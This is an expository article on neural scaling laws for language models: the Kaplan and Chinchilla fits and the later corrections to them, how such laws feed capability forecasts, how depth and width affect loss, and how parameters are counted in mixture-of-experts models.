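# Parameter Count, Architecture and Non-Monotonic Scaling in Forecasts of AI Capabilities

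## What does a parameter-count scaling law say, and how does it become a forecast?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the computation used to train it. Researchers derive these laws by training many models, most of them small, and fitting a curve to the results. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the two most influential laws date from 2020 and 2022. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build on a given budget, and forecasters use them to estimate what models not yet built will be able to do.

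A scaling law has few inputs, usually the number of parameters in the model and the amount of text it was trained on. The formula leaves out how the layers were arranged, how good the text was, how the training ran and what structure it produced inside the model. How much these omissions weaken a forecast is unsettled. The question becomes pressing when a larger model scores worse than a smaller one, because the standard formulas cannot represent that result.

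### Basic terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that might come next. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training runs the model over a large body of text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. The parameter count, N, is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Some of the weights form the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers that the rest of the network can process. Some researchers include the embedding in N and others leave it out, and this inconsistency has caused a surprising number of problems.

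Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, C is roughly 6 × N × D. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and in about four more to calculate how the weight should change. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

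The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent, on a geometric average.

Most users care about downstream tasks rather than loss itself. These tasks test a specific ability, such as answering chemistry exam questions. Developers often release a model family, meaning several sizes under one name. Architecture and training may also differ between the sizes, so differences in downstream scores within a family may not be due to size alone.

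### From one variable to two

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding. Given plenty of data and enough training, the loss followed a power law in N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Here each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whether the model grows from 10 million parameters to 20 million or from 500 million to a billion. The constant N_c sets the scale and has no deeper meaning, since its value depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape, the ratio of its depth to its width, made little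 difference over a wide range, so N alone could represent the whole design.

Taken literally, the formula sends the loss to zero as N grows without limit. No model can do that, because natural text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten somewhere, though they saw no sign of it in their range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula and gave data a term of its own:

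L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text itself is unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from limited size, the amount by which even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the added loss from limited training, since a real model sees a finite sample of text and takes a finite number of steps. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With D fixed at 2 trillion tokens, they give the following values.

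| Parameters | Floor, E | Size penalty, A/N^α | Data penalty, B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.69 | 0.183 | 0.148 | 2.02 |
| 13 billion | 1.69 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.148 | 1.92 |

At a fixed D, increasing N changes only the size penalty. That penalty shrinks as N grows, so the predicted loss always falls, whatever positive values the coefficients take. If a larger model did worse on the same data, the result would count as an error in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models always to do better because they optimised all their models in the same way and ended each run when its loss on test text stopped improving. Their expectation was about loss and does not automatically apply to scores on downstream tasks.

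Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.035, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.3 to 13.7 percent. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed, which sets a run's initial weights and data order, moved the loss by roughly 0.02. Their models were much smaller, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the losses of neighbouring sizes in a family may be close enough for small differences in training to matter. Even an infinitely large model would only reach a loss of 1.84 in this example, because the data penalty would remain.

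The coefficients describe one kind of transformer trained on one mixture of web pages, books, news and code, mostly without repetition. Another architecture or dataset would need its own fit. The general form has worked well in other settings, but a forecaster who applies these coefficients to a 2026 model assumes that little of relevance has changed since 2022.

### Why the two laws gave opposite advice

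A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between more parameters and more tokens. Since C is about 6ND, doubling N halves D. In the two-variable formula, this shrinks the size penalty and increases the data penalty. Loss is lowest where a small change in N reduces one penalty by as much as it increases the other. The best model size is then proportional to C^a, with a = β/(α + β). An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and a higher exponent means that parameters should grow faster.

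Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponent at 0.73. On their figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the exponent at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They concluded that the large models of the day were far too big for the amount of data used to train them.

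They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which is four times larger. Chinchilla did better on nearly every comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. The two-variable formula is consistent with this result, giving a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. A law based only on parameter count would have predicted a lower loss for Gopher. Anyone who wants to treat a smaller model's better performance as a break in scaling therefore first needs to know how many tokens each model was trained on.

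Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed because of the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the weights, and developers usually lower it during a run. The earlier study had used a single long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

That explanation has not held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected its method one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets.

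| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer, which turns the network's final state into probabilities, accounts for much of the compute in a very small model and little in a large one. Leaving it out understated compute by roughly 90 percent for the smallest models and 10 percent for the largest, which changed the slope of the trend. The 2020 study also used the same warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, for all model sizes, and the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it had finished. Learning-rate decay,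 originally suspected as the cause, barely changed the exponent, and the final row reaches about 0.5 without it.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. The embedding holds a large share of a small model's weights (about half when the rest of the network has 10 million parameters), and that share shrinks as models grow. A count that omits the embedding therefore rises faster than the total, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. They simulated the 2022 loss formula over the model sizes of the 2020 study, left the embedding out of the count, and recovered exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 for the growth of the best model size with compute. When they trained five tiny models as a check, the exponent was 0.49 with the embedding and 0.74 without it.

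The two accounts differ on how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments, correcting for the output layer closed between 38 and 48 percent of the gap, and changes to warmup and tuning closed the rest. Porian and colleagues' stepwise experiments probably deserve more weight, since they used models of up to 901 million parameters, while the five models Pearce and Song trained as a check had under 5 million. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the counting rule even less importance. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters under six ways of counting, and each count gave a reasonable law. However, they had to try 256 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as learning rate and batch size, which the developer fixes before training) at each scale to get an accurate law,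 and with 4 or 16 combinations no law was visible. They were predicting loss, and a counting rule that has little effect on that prediction could still bias the estimate of the best split between N and D.

The 2022 law also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off a published chart, refitted the two-variable formula, and found that the original coefficients did not match the data. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best solution, as the original team later confirmed. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The refit gives around 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla.

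The corrected coefficients (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) raise the predicted losses in the worked example to 2.06, 2.03 and 1.96. The gap between 7 and 13 billion parameters stays at about 0.035. The whole curve has moved up by more than that gap, so the formula is more reliable for ranking sizes than for predicting the loss of any one model.

### How firm a fitted law is

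Few scaling studies have received this kind of audit, and many publish too little to allow one. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 released the scores or saved models that another team would need to check the result. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, a choice that partly explains why the two famous laws differ.

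A scaling law can also change with the choice of training runs used to fit it. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters and saved them at regular intervals. One standard fitting method, applied to all the saved models, gave an exponent of 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute. Applied only to models saved after 120 billion training tokens, it gave 0.80. A developer using the first exponent would put slightly more of any new compute into data than into parameters, while one using the second would put most of it into parameters.

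A close fit also doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation. The 2022 formula simply adds the size and data penalties. Kaplan and colleagues had also published a two-variable formula, in which size and data interact, so that a shortage of data changes how much extra size helps. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with separate exponents like those in the 2022 formula. On one large set of runs, it reports an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.995 for the additive formula and 0.998 for the combined one, too close to favor either formula clearly. But when extrapolating to larger N, the additive formula's error was three times as large, 1.48 against 0.47, though the two were nearly level on the most distant targets. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can extrapolate across, and only 13 of the 51 papers they surveyed had trained any model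 above 2 billion parameters.

### From a law to a date

To forecast from size when a language model will first score 80 percent on some exam, a forecaster starts by assuming how many parameters (N) and tokens (D) the leading developers will use in each coming year. The scaling law converts each year's N and D into a loss, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts the loss into an exam score. The forecast date is the first year in which the predicted score reaches 80 percent.

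The first assumption is about people's decisions, which can change abruptly. In early 2022 a forecaster could have extrapolated confidently from the parameter counts of GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Chinchilla then outperformed all three with 70 billion parameters. The number of training tokens has no fixed relation to model size either. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer with many users has a reason to train one on more tokens than that.

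Small errors grow at the next link, from size and data to loss. If the predicted loss for the 13-billion-parameter model in the worked example is off by 0.02 in either direction, that is equivalent, with the data held fixed, to mistaking the model for one with 9 billion or 20 billion parameters. If the largest models doubled in size every year, that range would span a little over a year, not counting any uncertainty about the exam score.

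The link from loss to score varies by task. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) left out loss and fitted scores on nine language tasks directly to parameter count. They used small text classifiers and extrapolated to one about ten times larger, with 85 million parameters. For SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension test, they predicted a score of 0.893 and the model scored 0.880. For CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, they predicted 0.305 and the model scored 0.369. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores did not rise steadily with size. These models are old and very small, so the numbers should not be applied to current systems, but Lourie and colleagues still describe the record of downstream laws as mixed. They rely instead on a finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds only while the training data stays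 the same. Over a forecast of several years, the data will change several times. Some abilities, called emergent, also stay near chance in small models and then rise sharply, so a curve fitted to the flat part would give little sign of the rise.

The last link, from score to date, has failed in at least one well-documented case. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score at future dates, and their average was 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a score of 67.6 percent for Chinchilla in March 2022, so a model had passed the score expected for June 2023 at least fifteen months early. The forecasters may not have been using a scaling law, and one test is weak evidence about forecasting in general. But Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with no more compute and a quarter of the parameters.

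## Does the arrangement of layers change what a parameter is worth?

The standard scaling laws treat two models with equal parameter counts as interchangeable, however their designers divided the parameters among layers. For a transformer, the count outside the embedding is roughly

N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

Depth is the number of layers, and width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the usual design, the attention block has 4 × width² weights and the feed-forward block has 8 × width², for a total of 12 × width² per layer. Halving the width therefore allows four times as many layers with the same number of parameters.

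Kaplan and colleagues trained models at very different points along this trade-off.

| Layers | Width | Width ÷ depth | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,288 | 715 | 1.32 billion |
| 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1.47 billion |
| 207 | 768 | 3.7 | 1.47 billion |

After correcting for the small difference in N, the six-layer model's loss was within 3 percent of the 48-layer model's. Changing the number of attention heads or the size of the feed-forward block at fixed N also made little difference. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, clearly deviated from the common trend. The models followed this trend closely only when N excluded the embedding parameters. When N included them, depth appeared to matter a great deal, because a shallow model of a given size is wider and has a larger share of its parameters in the embedding.

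Under the 2020 law, a model needs about 1.5 times as many parameters to lower its loss by 3 percent, so the six-layer model could perform like a model with as little as two thirds of its parameters. The 3 percent difference is up to 0.07 in absolute loss, about three times the seed noise the same team estimated. The effect of shape is hard to see on a chart covering six orders of magnitude in N, but it could matter when comparing two neighbouring sizes in a family.

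Models with equal N don't use quite the same amount of compute either. Attention needs extra operations, whose number grows with depth × width and with text length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, at 1,024 tokens these add about 2 percent to the compute needed to run the six-layer model and 11 percent for the 207-layer one. McLeish and colleagues found the 6 × N × D rule too rough for comparing very wide and very narrow models, and wrote their own operation count for the Gemstones suite.

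### What width and depth contribute

Width limits how much a model can represent at once. Language models seem to represent far more features of a text than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features therefore share directions and interfere with one another. A wider model gives them more room, which reduces the interference. Depth sets how many processing steps the model can apply to these representations before making a prediction.

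Levine, Wies and colleagues argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) that the result Kaplan and colleagues reported that same year hid two regimes. They used separation rank to measure a network's capacity to relate two halves of its input. A rank of 1 means that the network handles the halves independently, and higher ranks allow more elaborate dependence. They proved that, up to a depth of about log₃(width), this capacity grows so quickly with each layer that a shallower network would need an enormous width to match it. Beyond that depth, extra layers and extra width help about equally. The proof applies to a simplified network without the usual activation functions and normalization.

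They then trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. For each pair of neighbouring depths, they looked for the size at which the deeper design began to win, and fitted

ln(width) = 5.039 + 0.0555 × depth

On this fit, doubling the width justifies about 12 more layers. The theory correctly predicted the logarithmic form, but not the numbers. At a width of 1,024, the threshold is about 6 layers in the theory and 34 in the fit. The experiments also showed that deeper networks did worse at small sizes than shallower ones with the same N, which the theory had not predicted. A model can therefore be too deep for its size as well as too shallow. Levine and colleagues projected that GPT-3, with 96 layers, would have done better with 80, and that the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the same family should have had 47 layers instead of 32. The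 GPT-3 projection extrapolates to a model almost 300 times the size of the largest one they trained.

### Giving width and depth their own terms

A more direct approach is to split the size penalty in the 2022 law in two. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, proposed

L = E + c_w/w^p + c_ℓ/ℓ^q + B/D^β

where w is width, ℓ is depth, and the other terms are those of the 2022 law. They fitted it to about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla study and obtained p = 0.98 ± 0.08 and q = 1.2 ± 0.3, with an average error of 0.4 percent. Doubling the depth thus roughly halves the part of the loss that limited depth causes, and the same holds for width. The depth exponent is much less certain, probably because developers tend to increase width and depth together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

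To explain the inverse relation, Liu and colleagues measured how much each layer changes a token's representation in Pythia, a family of open models. In the 410-million-parameter version, the first and last layers made large changes, while the middle layers made small and fairly even ones for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer changed the representation less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. This looks more like many similar corrections whose errors partly cancel than like layers that each add a new level of abstraction. When independent errors are averaged, the expected squared error falls in inverse proportion to their number, which would produce the inverse relation. Kaplan and colleagues had already remarked that shape would matter little if deep transformers behaved like ensembles of shallower ones.

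A toy model also supports this account. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, trained small attention networks to find the two most relevant items in a context and average their values. With ordinary nonlinear attention, the reducible error fell roughly as 1/depth regardless of the data's statistics. With linear attention, which cannot pick out single items, extra layers soon stopped helping. The design makes the result less surprising, because every layer reads the same unchanged context and the network averages the layers' answers. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs after relaxing those simplifications, but the evidence that large models work this way is still indirect.

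### Why a good shape brings back a simple law in N

If width and depth have separate effects, it is odd that a formula containing only N fits so well. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer an explanation. They set both exponents to exactly 1, so that the size penalty is c_w/w + c_ℓ/ℓ, and looked for the shape that minimises it while N stays fixed. The answer is a constant ratio:

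w/ℓ = c_w / (2c_ℓ)

When designers hold this ratio fixed, width and depth both grow as the cube root of N, so both penalties shrink as 1/N^(1/3) and their sum has the form A/N^(1/3). This is nearly the size term of the 2022 law, whose published exponent was 0.34. On this account, parameter count works as a summary because developers keep their models close to one shape, and the coefficient A includes the effect of that shape.

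Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio for the Chinchilla data is about 64. Under their formula, a ratio x times the best one increases the size penalty at fixed N by a factor of (2/3)x^(−1/3) + (1/3)x^(2/3). The cube of that factor is how many times as many parameters the model would need to offset the poor ratio.

| Width ÷ depth | Size penalty relative to best shape | Worth of a parameter |
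|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 1.06 | 0.84 |
| 180 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 1.26 | 0.50 |

Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss, the part above the floor E. Their simplified formula gives closer to 7 percent at the two ends of that range, which is still small for a ninefold difference in shape.

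The formula overestimates the loss of very shallow models. For Kaplan and colleagues' six-layer model, it roughly doubles the size penalty, which would add about 0.3 to the loss, but the measured gap was at most 0.07. Liu and Gore describe their law as an approximation for large widths and depths, so it may not hold for a model with only six layers. The table is probably a fair guide near the middle but overstates the penalty for the widest shapes.

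### The case that extra layers do harm

In all these formulas, adding a layer without changing the width lowers the loss. Fahim and Karim (2026) claim in *The Depth Delusion* that adding layers beyond a certain depth raises it. They trained 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers and 27 million to nearly 7 billion parameters. Five of the models with a width of 512 show the pattern.

| Layers | Parameters, with embeddings | Loss |
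|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 million | 3.945 |
| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The 24-layer model has 25 percent more parameters than the 16-layer one but a higher loss, and the 32-layer model's loss falls most of the way back to the 16-layer model's. Fahim and Karim also compared shapes at roughly equal N. Near 1 billion parameters, the best model had 24 layers and a loss of 2.821, against 2.978 with 80 layers. Near 3 billion, 40 layers gave 2.519 and 72 layers gave 2.681. Near 7 billion they trained only two models, and 32 layers gave 2.298 and 64 layers gave 2.417. This 0.12 gap is over three times the improvement that the 2022 law predicts for going from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

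Their explanation is that the early layers of a deep, narrow model learn slowly because the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight should change, fades as it passes back through the layers. They measured this fading after 1,000 training steps, when the learning rate was halfway through its warmup. They also trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning.

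The experiments have more serious weaknesses. Fahim and Karim trained each shape once, with the same seed, and reasoned that any difference must come from the shape. But models of different shapes have different initial weights even with the same seed, and a single run doesn't show how much results would vary between repeats. The rise of 0.033 between 16 and 24 layers is not far above the seed noise of 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. Noise may not fully explain the rise, though, since Levine and colleagues retrained 11 of their networks three times each and found the loss stable to its third digit.

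The learning rate is the more likely cause. Every model had the same peak learning rate, and Porian and colleagues had already shown that tuning the optimizer for each size can change the conclusions of a scaling study. A rate that suits 16 layers may be wrong for 24 or 64, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of an unsuitable learning rate.

The theory built on these runs is weaker still. In the fitted formula, the exponent for parameter count is 0.22, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.65. That interval includes zero, so the fit does not establish that more parameters help at all. Fahim and Karim's main rule is that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, but their derivation sets the depth penalty to zero. Depth and width then enter only as depth × width², so under the formula no shape is better than any other. Putting their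 numbers into the final equation also gives 0.28 for both exponents, rather than 0.12 and 0.34. Between their best models near 1 and 3 billion parameters, depth rose from 24 to 40 layers and width from 1,792 to 2,432, so depth grew faster than width, contrary to the rule.

Fahim and Karim also report the 64-layer model's size inconsistently, as 7.08 billion parameters in one place and 6.38 billion elsewhere. Its dimensions imply the lower figure, which makes it about 7 percent smaller than the 32-layer model. The difference in size explains less than 0.01 of the gap in loss, but it means the pair can't be used as an example of a larger model doing worse.

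Fahim and Karim's warning about existing large models deserves little weight. They use a limit of 2.43 × ln(width) to calculate that GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers, but the same limit gives 19 layers for their best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40. They also report that a power law with exponent 0.44 fits their gradient measurements much better than a logarithm. If the limit is 16 layers at width 512, as they found, the power law gives a limit of about 65 layers for GPT-3.

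The comparisons near 1 and 3 billion parameters are still informative. The best ratios of width to depth there were 75 and 61, close to Liu and Gore's 64, and the deepest models did clearly worse. This agrees with Levine and colleagues that a model can be too deep for its size. The 7-billion result doesn't fit this pattern. The 32-layer model has a ratio of 128 and the 64-layer model a ratio of 44, so the deeper model should do slightly better under Liu and Gore's formula. Instead, the shallower model did better by 0.12, which suggests that either the formula failed or the deep run trained badly.

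### Adjusting the training to the depth

Several methods keep deep networks trainable, usually by changing the initial weights, the learning rate or the strength of each layer's contribution as depth grows. One is CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues introduced in 2025. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that adjusting the set-up to the depth changes how efficient deep models are. Fahim and Karim used none of these methods, and they concede that using them might raise their limit.

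For the Gemstones models, McLeish and colleagues used a learning rate and initialization designed to carry over between sizes and shapes. At the larger sizes, they trained a conventional, a wide and a deep model for each parameter count. The deeper models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, and the models ranked in the same order on four collections of web text. These results don't prove that the learning rate caused Fahim and Karim's result, because the data and other settings also differed. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the deep Gemstones model near 1 billion parameters had 36 layers, and Fahim and Karim's 48-layer model of that size was only 0.018 worse than their best.

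The wider Gemstones models did better per hour of GPU time. McLeish and colleagues attribute this to their software, which split each layer across many chips but did not place different layers on different chips. A developer may choose a wider model because it trains faster, even if a deeper one would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

Sun and colleagues trained models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, and found that as the parameter count N increases, the best depth grows faster (as N^0.46) than the best width (as N^0.27). When they predicted the losses at one size from a formula fitted to the other sizes, including shape reduced the typical error from 0.084 to 0.070. They used a single training recipe without tuning it for depth, on small models that read text one byte at a time, and they make no claim about large models. Extrapolating their formula to 6.7 billion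 parameters gives a best depth of about 300 layers.

The other studies disagree too once their formulas leave the range of the experiments.

| | Layers at 6.7 billion parameters | Layers at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family, as built | 32 | 96 |
| Levine and colleagues | 54 | 80 |
| Liu and Gore, ratio of 64 | 51 | 153 |
| Fahim and Karim, logarithmic limit | 21 | 25 |

Levine and colleagues nearly agree with Liu and Gore at the smaller size, even though one formula has depth growing with the logarithm of width and the other has it growing in proportion to width. At 175 billion parameters, they differ by almost a factor of two. The best shape for a very large model is still an open question, but the answer matters less for loss because loss changes little near the optimum.

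### Shape and reasoning tasks

Two models with equal loss can perform differently on a given task, and depth is an obvious possible reason. A problem with several dependent steps could require several layers in sequence, which extra width cannot supply.

The evidence so far is suggestive at best. McLeish and colleagues tested the Gemstones on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. At about 1 billion parameters and roughly the same compute, average accuracy rose from the 8-layer model to the 18-layer and 36-layer ones. The deeper models also had lower loss, so the result doesn't show whether depth helps reasoning separately from lowering loss. When they predicted benchmark scores from loss, their data scattered more widely around the curve than in earlier work, and they suspected the variety of shapes was the cause. If so, shape affects scores in some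 way that loss doesn't capture.

Earlier studies differ on how much a model's shape matters. Tay and colleagues reported in 2022 that shape strongly affected task scores after fine-tuning, but not the loss in pretraining. Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best ratio of width to depth depended on the kind of data, and was only about 5 for models trained on mathematics. Petty and colleagues, however, concluded in 2024 that depth brings diminishing returns in transformers with under 400 million parameters, in a study that included tests of combining familiar elements in new ways. Google's developers found that a deeper 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model slightly outperformed a wider one across benchmarks, but they gave few details of the experiment.

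Most of the Gemstones benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which may need few steps that build on one another. A better test would compare models of different shapes, with equal N and equal loss, on problems where researchers can vary the number of such steps. Until there are firm results from such tests, forecasters should allow more uncertainty about how shape affects multi-step reasoning than about how it affects loss.

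### How large the error is in practice

Developers use a narrower range of shapes than these experiments did. The ratio of width to depth runs from 43 to 128 in the GPT-3 family, and is 102 for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 156 for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. By Liu and Gore's formula, a ratio of 156 raises the size penalty by about 10 percent, which is equivalent to losing a quarter of the parameters. In a 7-billion-parameter model, that adds about 0.02 to the loss. This is similar to the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues found, and roughly half the predicted difference in loss between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-3's ratio of 128 would add about 0.01 to the same model's loss.

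Fahim and Karim's measurements suggest errors of a similar size on the wide side and larger ones on the deep side. Near 1 billion parameters, all their models with ratios between 27 and 213 had losses within 0.03 of one another. Near 3 billion, moving from a ratio of 61 to 240 raised the loss by 0.034, while moving from 61 to 39 raised it by 0.066. Some of the larger increase may come from the untuned learning rate, but a developer who doesn't tune for depth would see the same increase.

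In a forecast based on loss, ignoring shape usually misstates the effective parameter count by a quarter or less. If the largest models doubled in size every year, an error of a quarter would shift the forecast date by about five months. The error is also too small to make a well-trained model do worse than a model half its size. On Liu and Gore's formula, doubling N outweighs the effect of any ratio between about 13 and 256, a range that includes every production model mentioned here. Shape could still reverse the order of two models whose parameter counts differ by only 10 or 20 percent.

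## What does parameter count mean when a model uses some weights rarely and others repeatedly?

Designs that use some weights rarely or repeatedly cause much larger errors than the arrangement of layers does, because the 6 × N × D rule assumes that every weight is used once per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model leaves most weights unused for any given token, while a looped model uses the same weights several times. Such a model can have several defensible values of N, which may differ by a factor of 30 or more.

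### How a mixture-of-experts layer handles a token

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward block of a transformer layer with many parallel networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses among them. The router multiplies the token's representation x by a matrix of its own weights, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and skips every other expert. Each chosen expert f_i processes x separately, and the layer adds up the results:

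output = Σ g_i(x) × f_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

The weights g_i come from the router's scores, so an expert with a higher score contributes more. Many designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token. Attention works as it does in a dense model. The router selects experts separately for each token at every layer, and developers usually add a balancing rule so that it doesn't send most tokens to a few experts.

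The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the experts chosen for a token and the parts that always run. Adding experts without raising k, the number chosen per token, increases the total but leaves the active count, and so the compute per token, almost unchanged.

V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in September 2026, shows how far total and active parameter counts can diverge. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 40 layers with a width of 5,120, and each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert has three 5,120 × 2,304 matrices, or 35.4 million weights in total. Together, the experts hold about 545 billion of the model's 552 billion backbone parameters. In each layer, a token passes through six routed experts and the shared one, which adds up to 9.9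 billion weights across all 40 layers. Attention and the other parts that always run bring the published active count to 16 billion.

| Way of counting | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|
| Total, including lookup tables | 748 billion |
| Total, backbone only | 552 billion |
| Active when generating a token | 16 billion |
| Active when reading a prompt | 8 billion |
| Operations per generated token (2 × active) | about 32 billion |
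| Operations per prompt token (2 × active) | about 16 billion |

The active parameter count is lower for a prompt because nearly all prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 layers. The later layers get their information about the prompt from layer 20's output. The operation estimates exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. That work is small here, since increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the compute per generated token by only a quarter.

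DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens. The model has to predict every token during training, so it should use all 40 layers throughout. Training compute can then be estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the backbone's total parameter count instead would overstate training compute by a factor of about 35.

### How much sparse experts save

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, extended the dense law to cover experts. They took transformers of six sizes, replaced every other feed-forward block with 2 to 512 experts, and sent each token to one expert. With dense baselines and three methods of routing, this made 168 models, the largest with about 200 billion total parameters. Their law is

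log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the number of parameters that one token uses and E is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at the extremes. Both a and b are negative, so size and experts each lower the loss, but c is positive, so experts help less as N grows. For their dense models, the loss fell with nearly the same exponent as in Kaplan and colleagues' law.

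Clark and colleagues used the law to calculate an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. By their coefficients, a model with 64 experts, the best routing method and 100 million active parameters is equivalent to a dense model of about 460 million. With 1 billion active parameters and roughly 22 billion in total, it is equivalent to a dense model of about 3.1 billion. The advantage disappears at 937 billion active parameters, or at about 85 billion with the two weaker routing methods. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and expected the cutoff to rise with more data.

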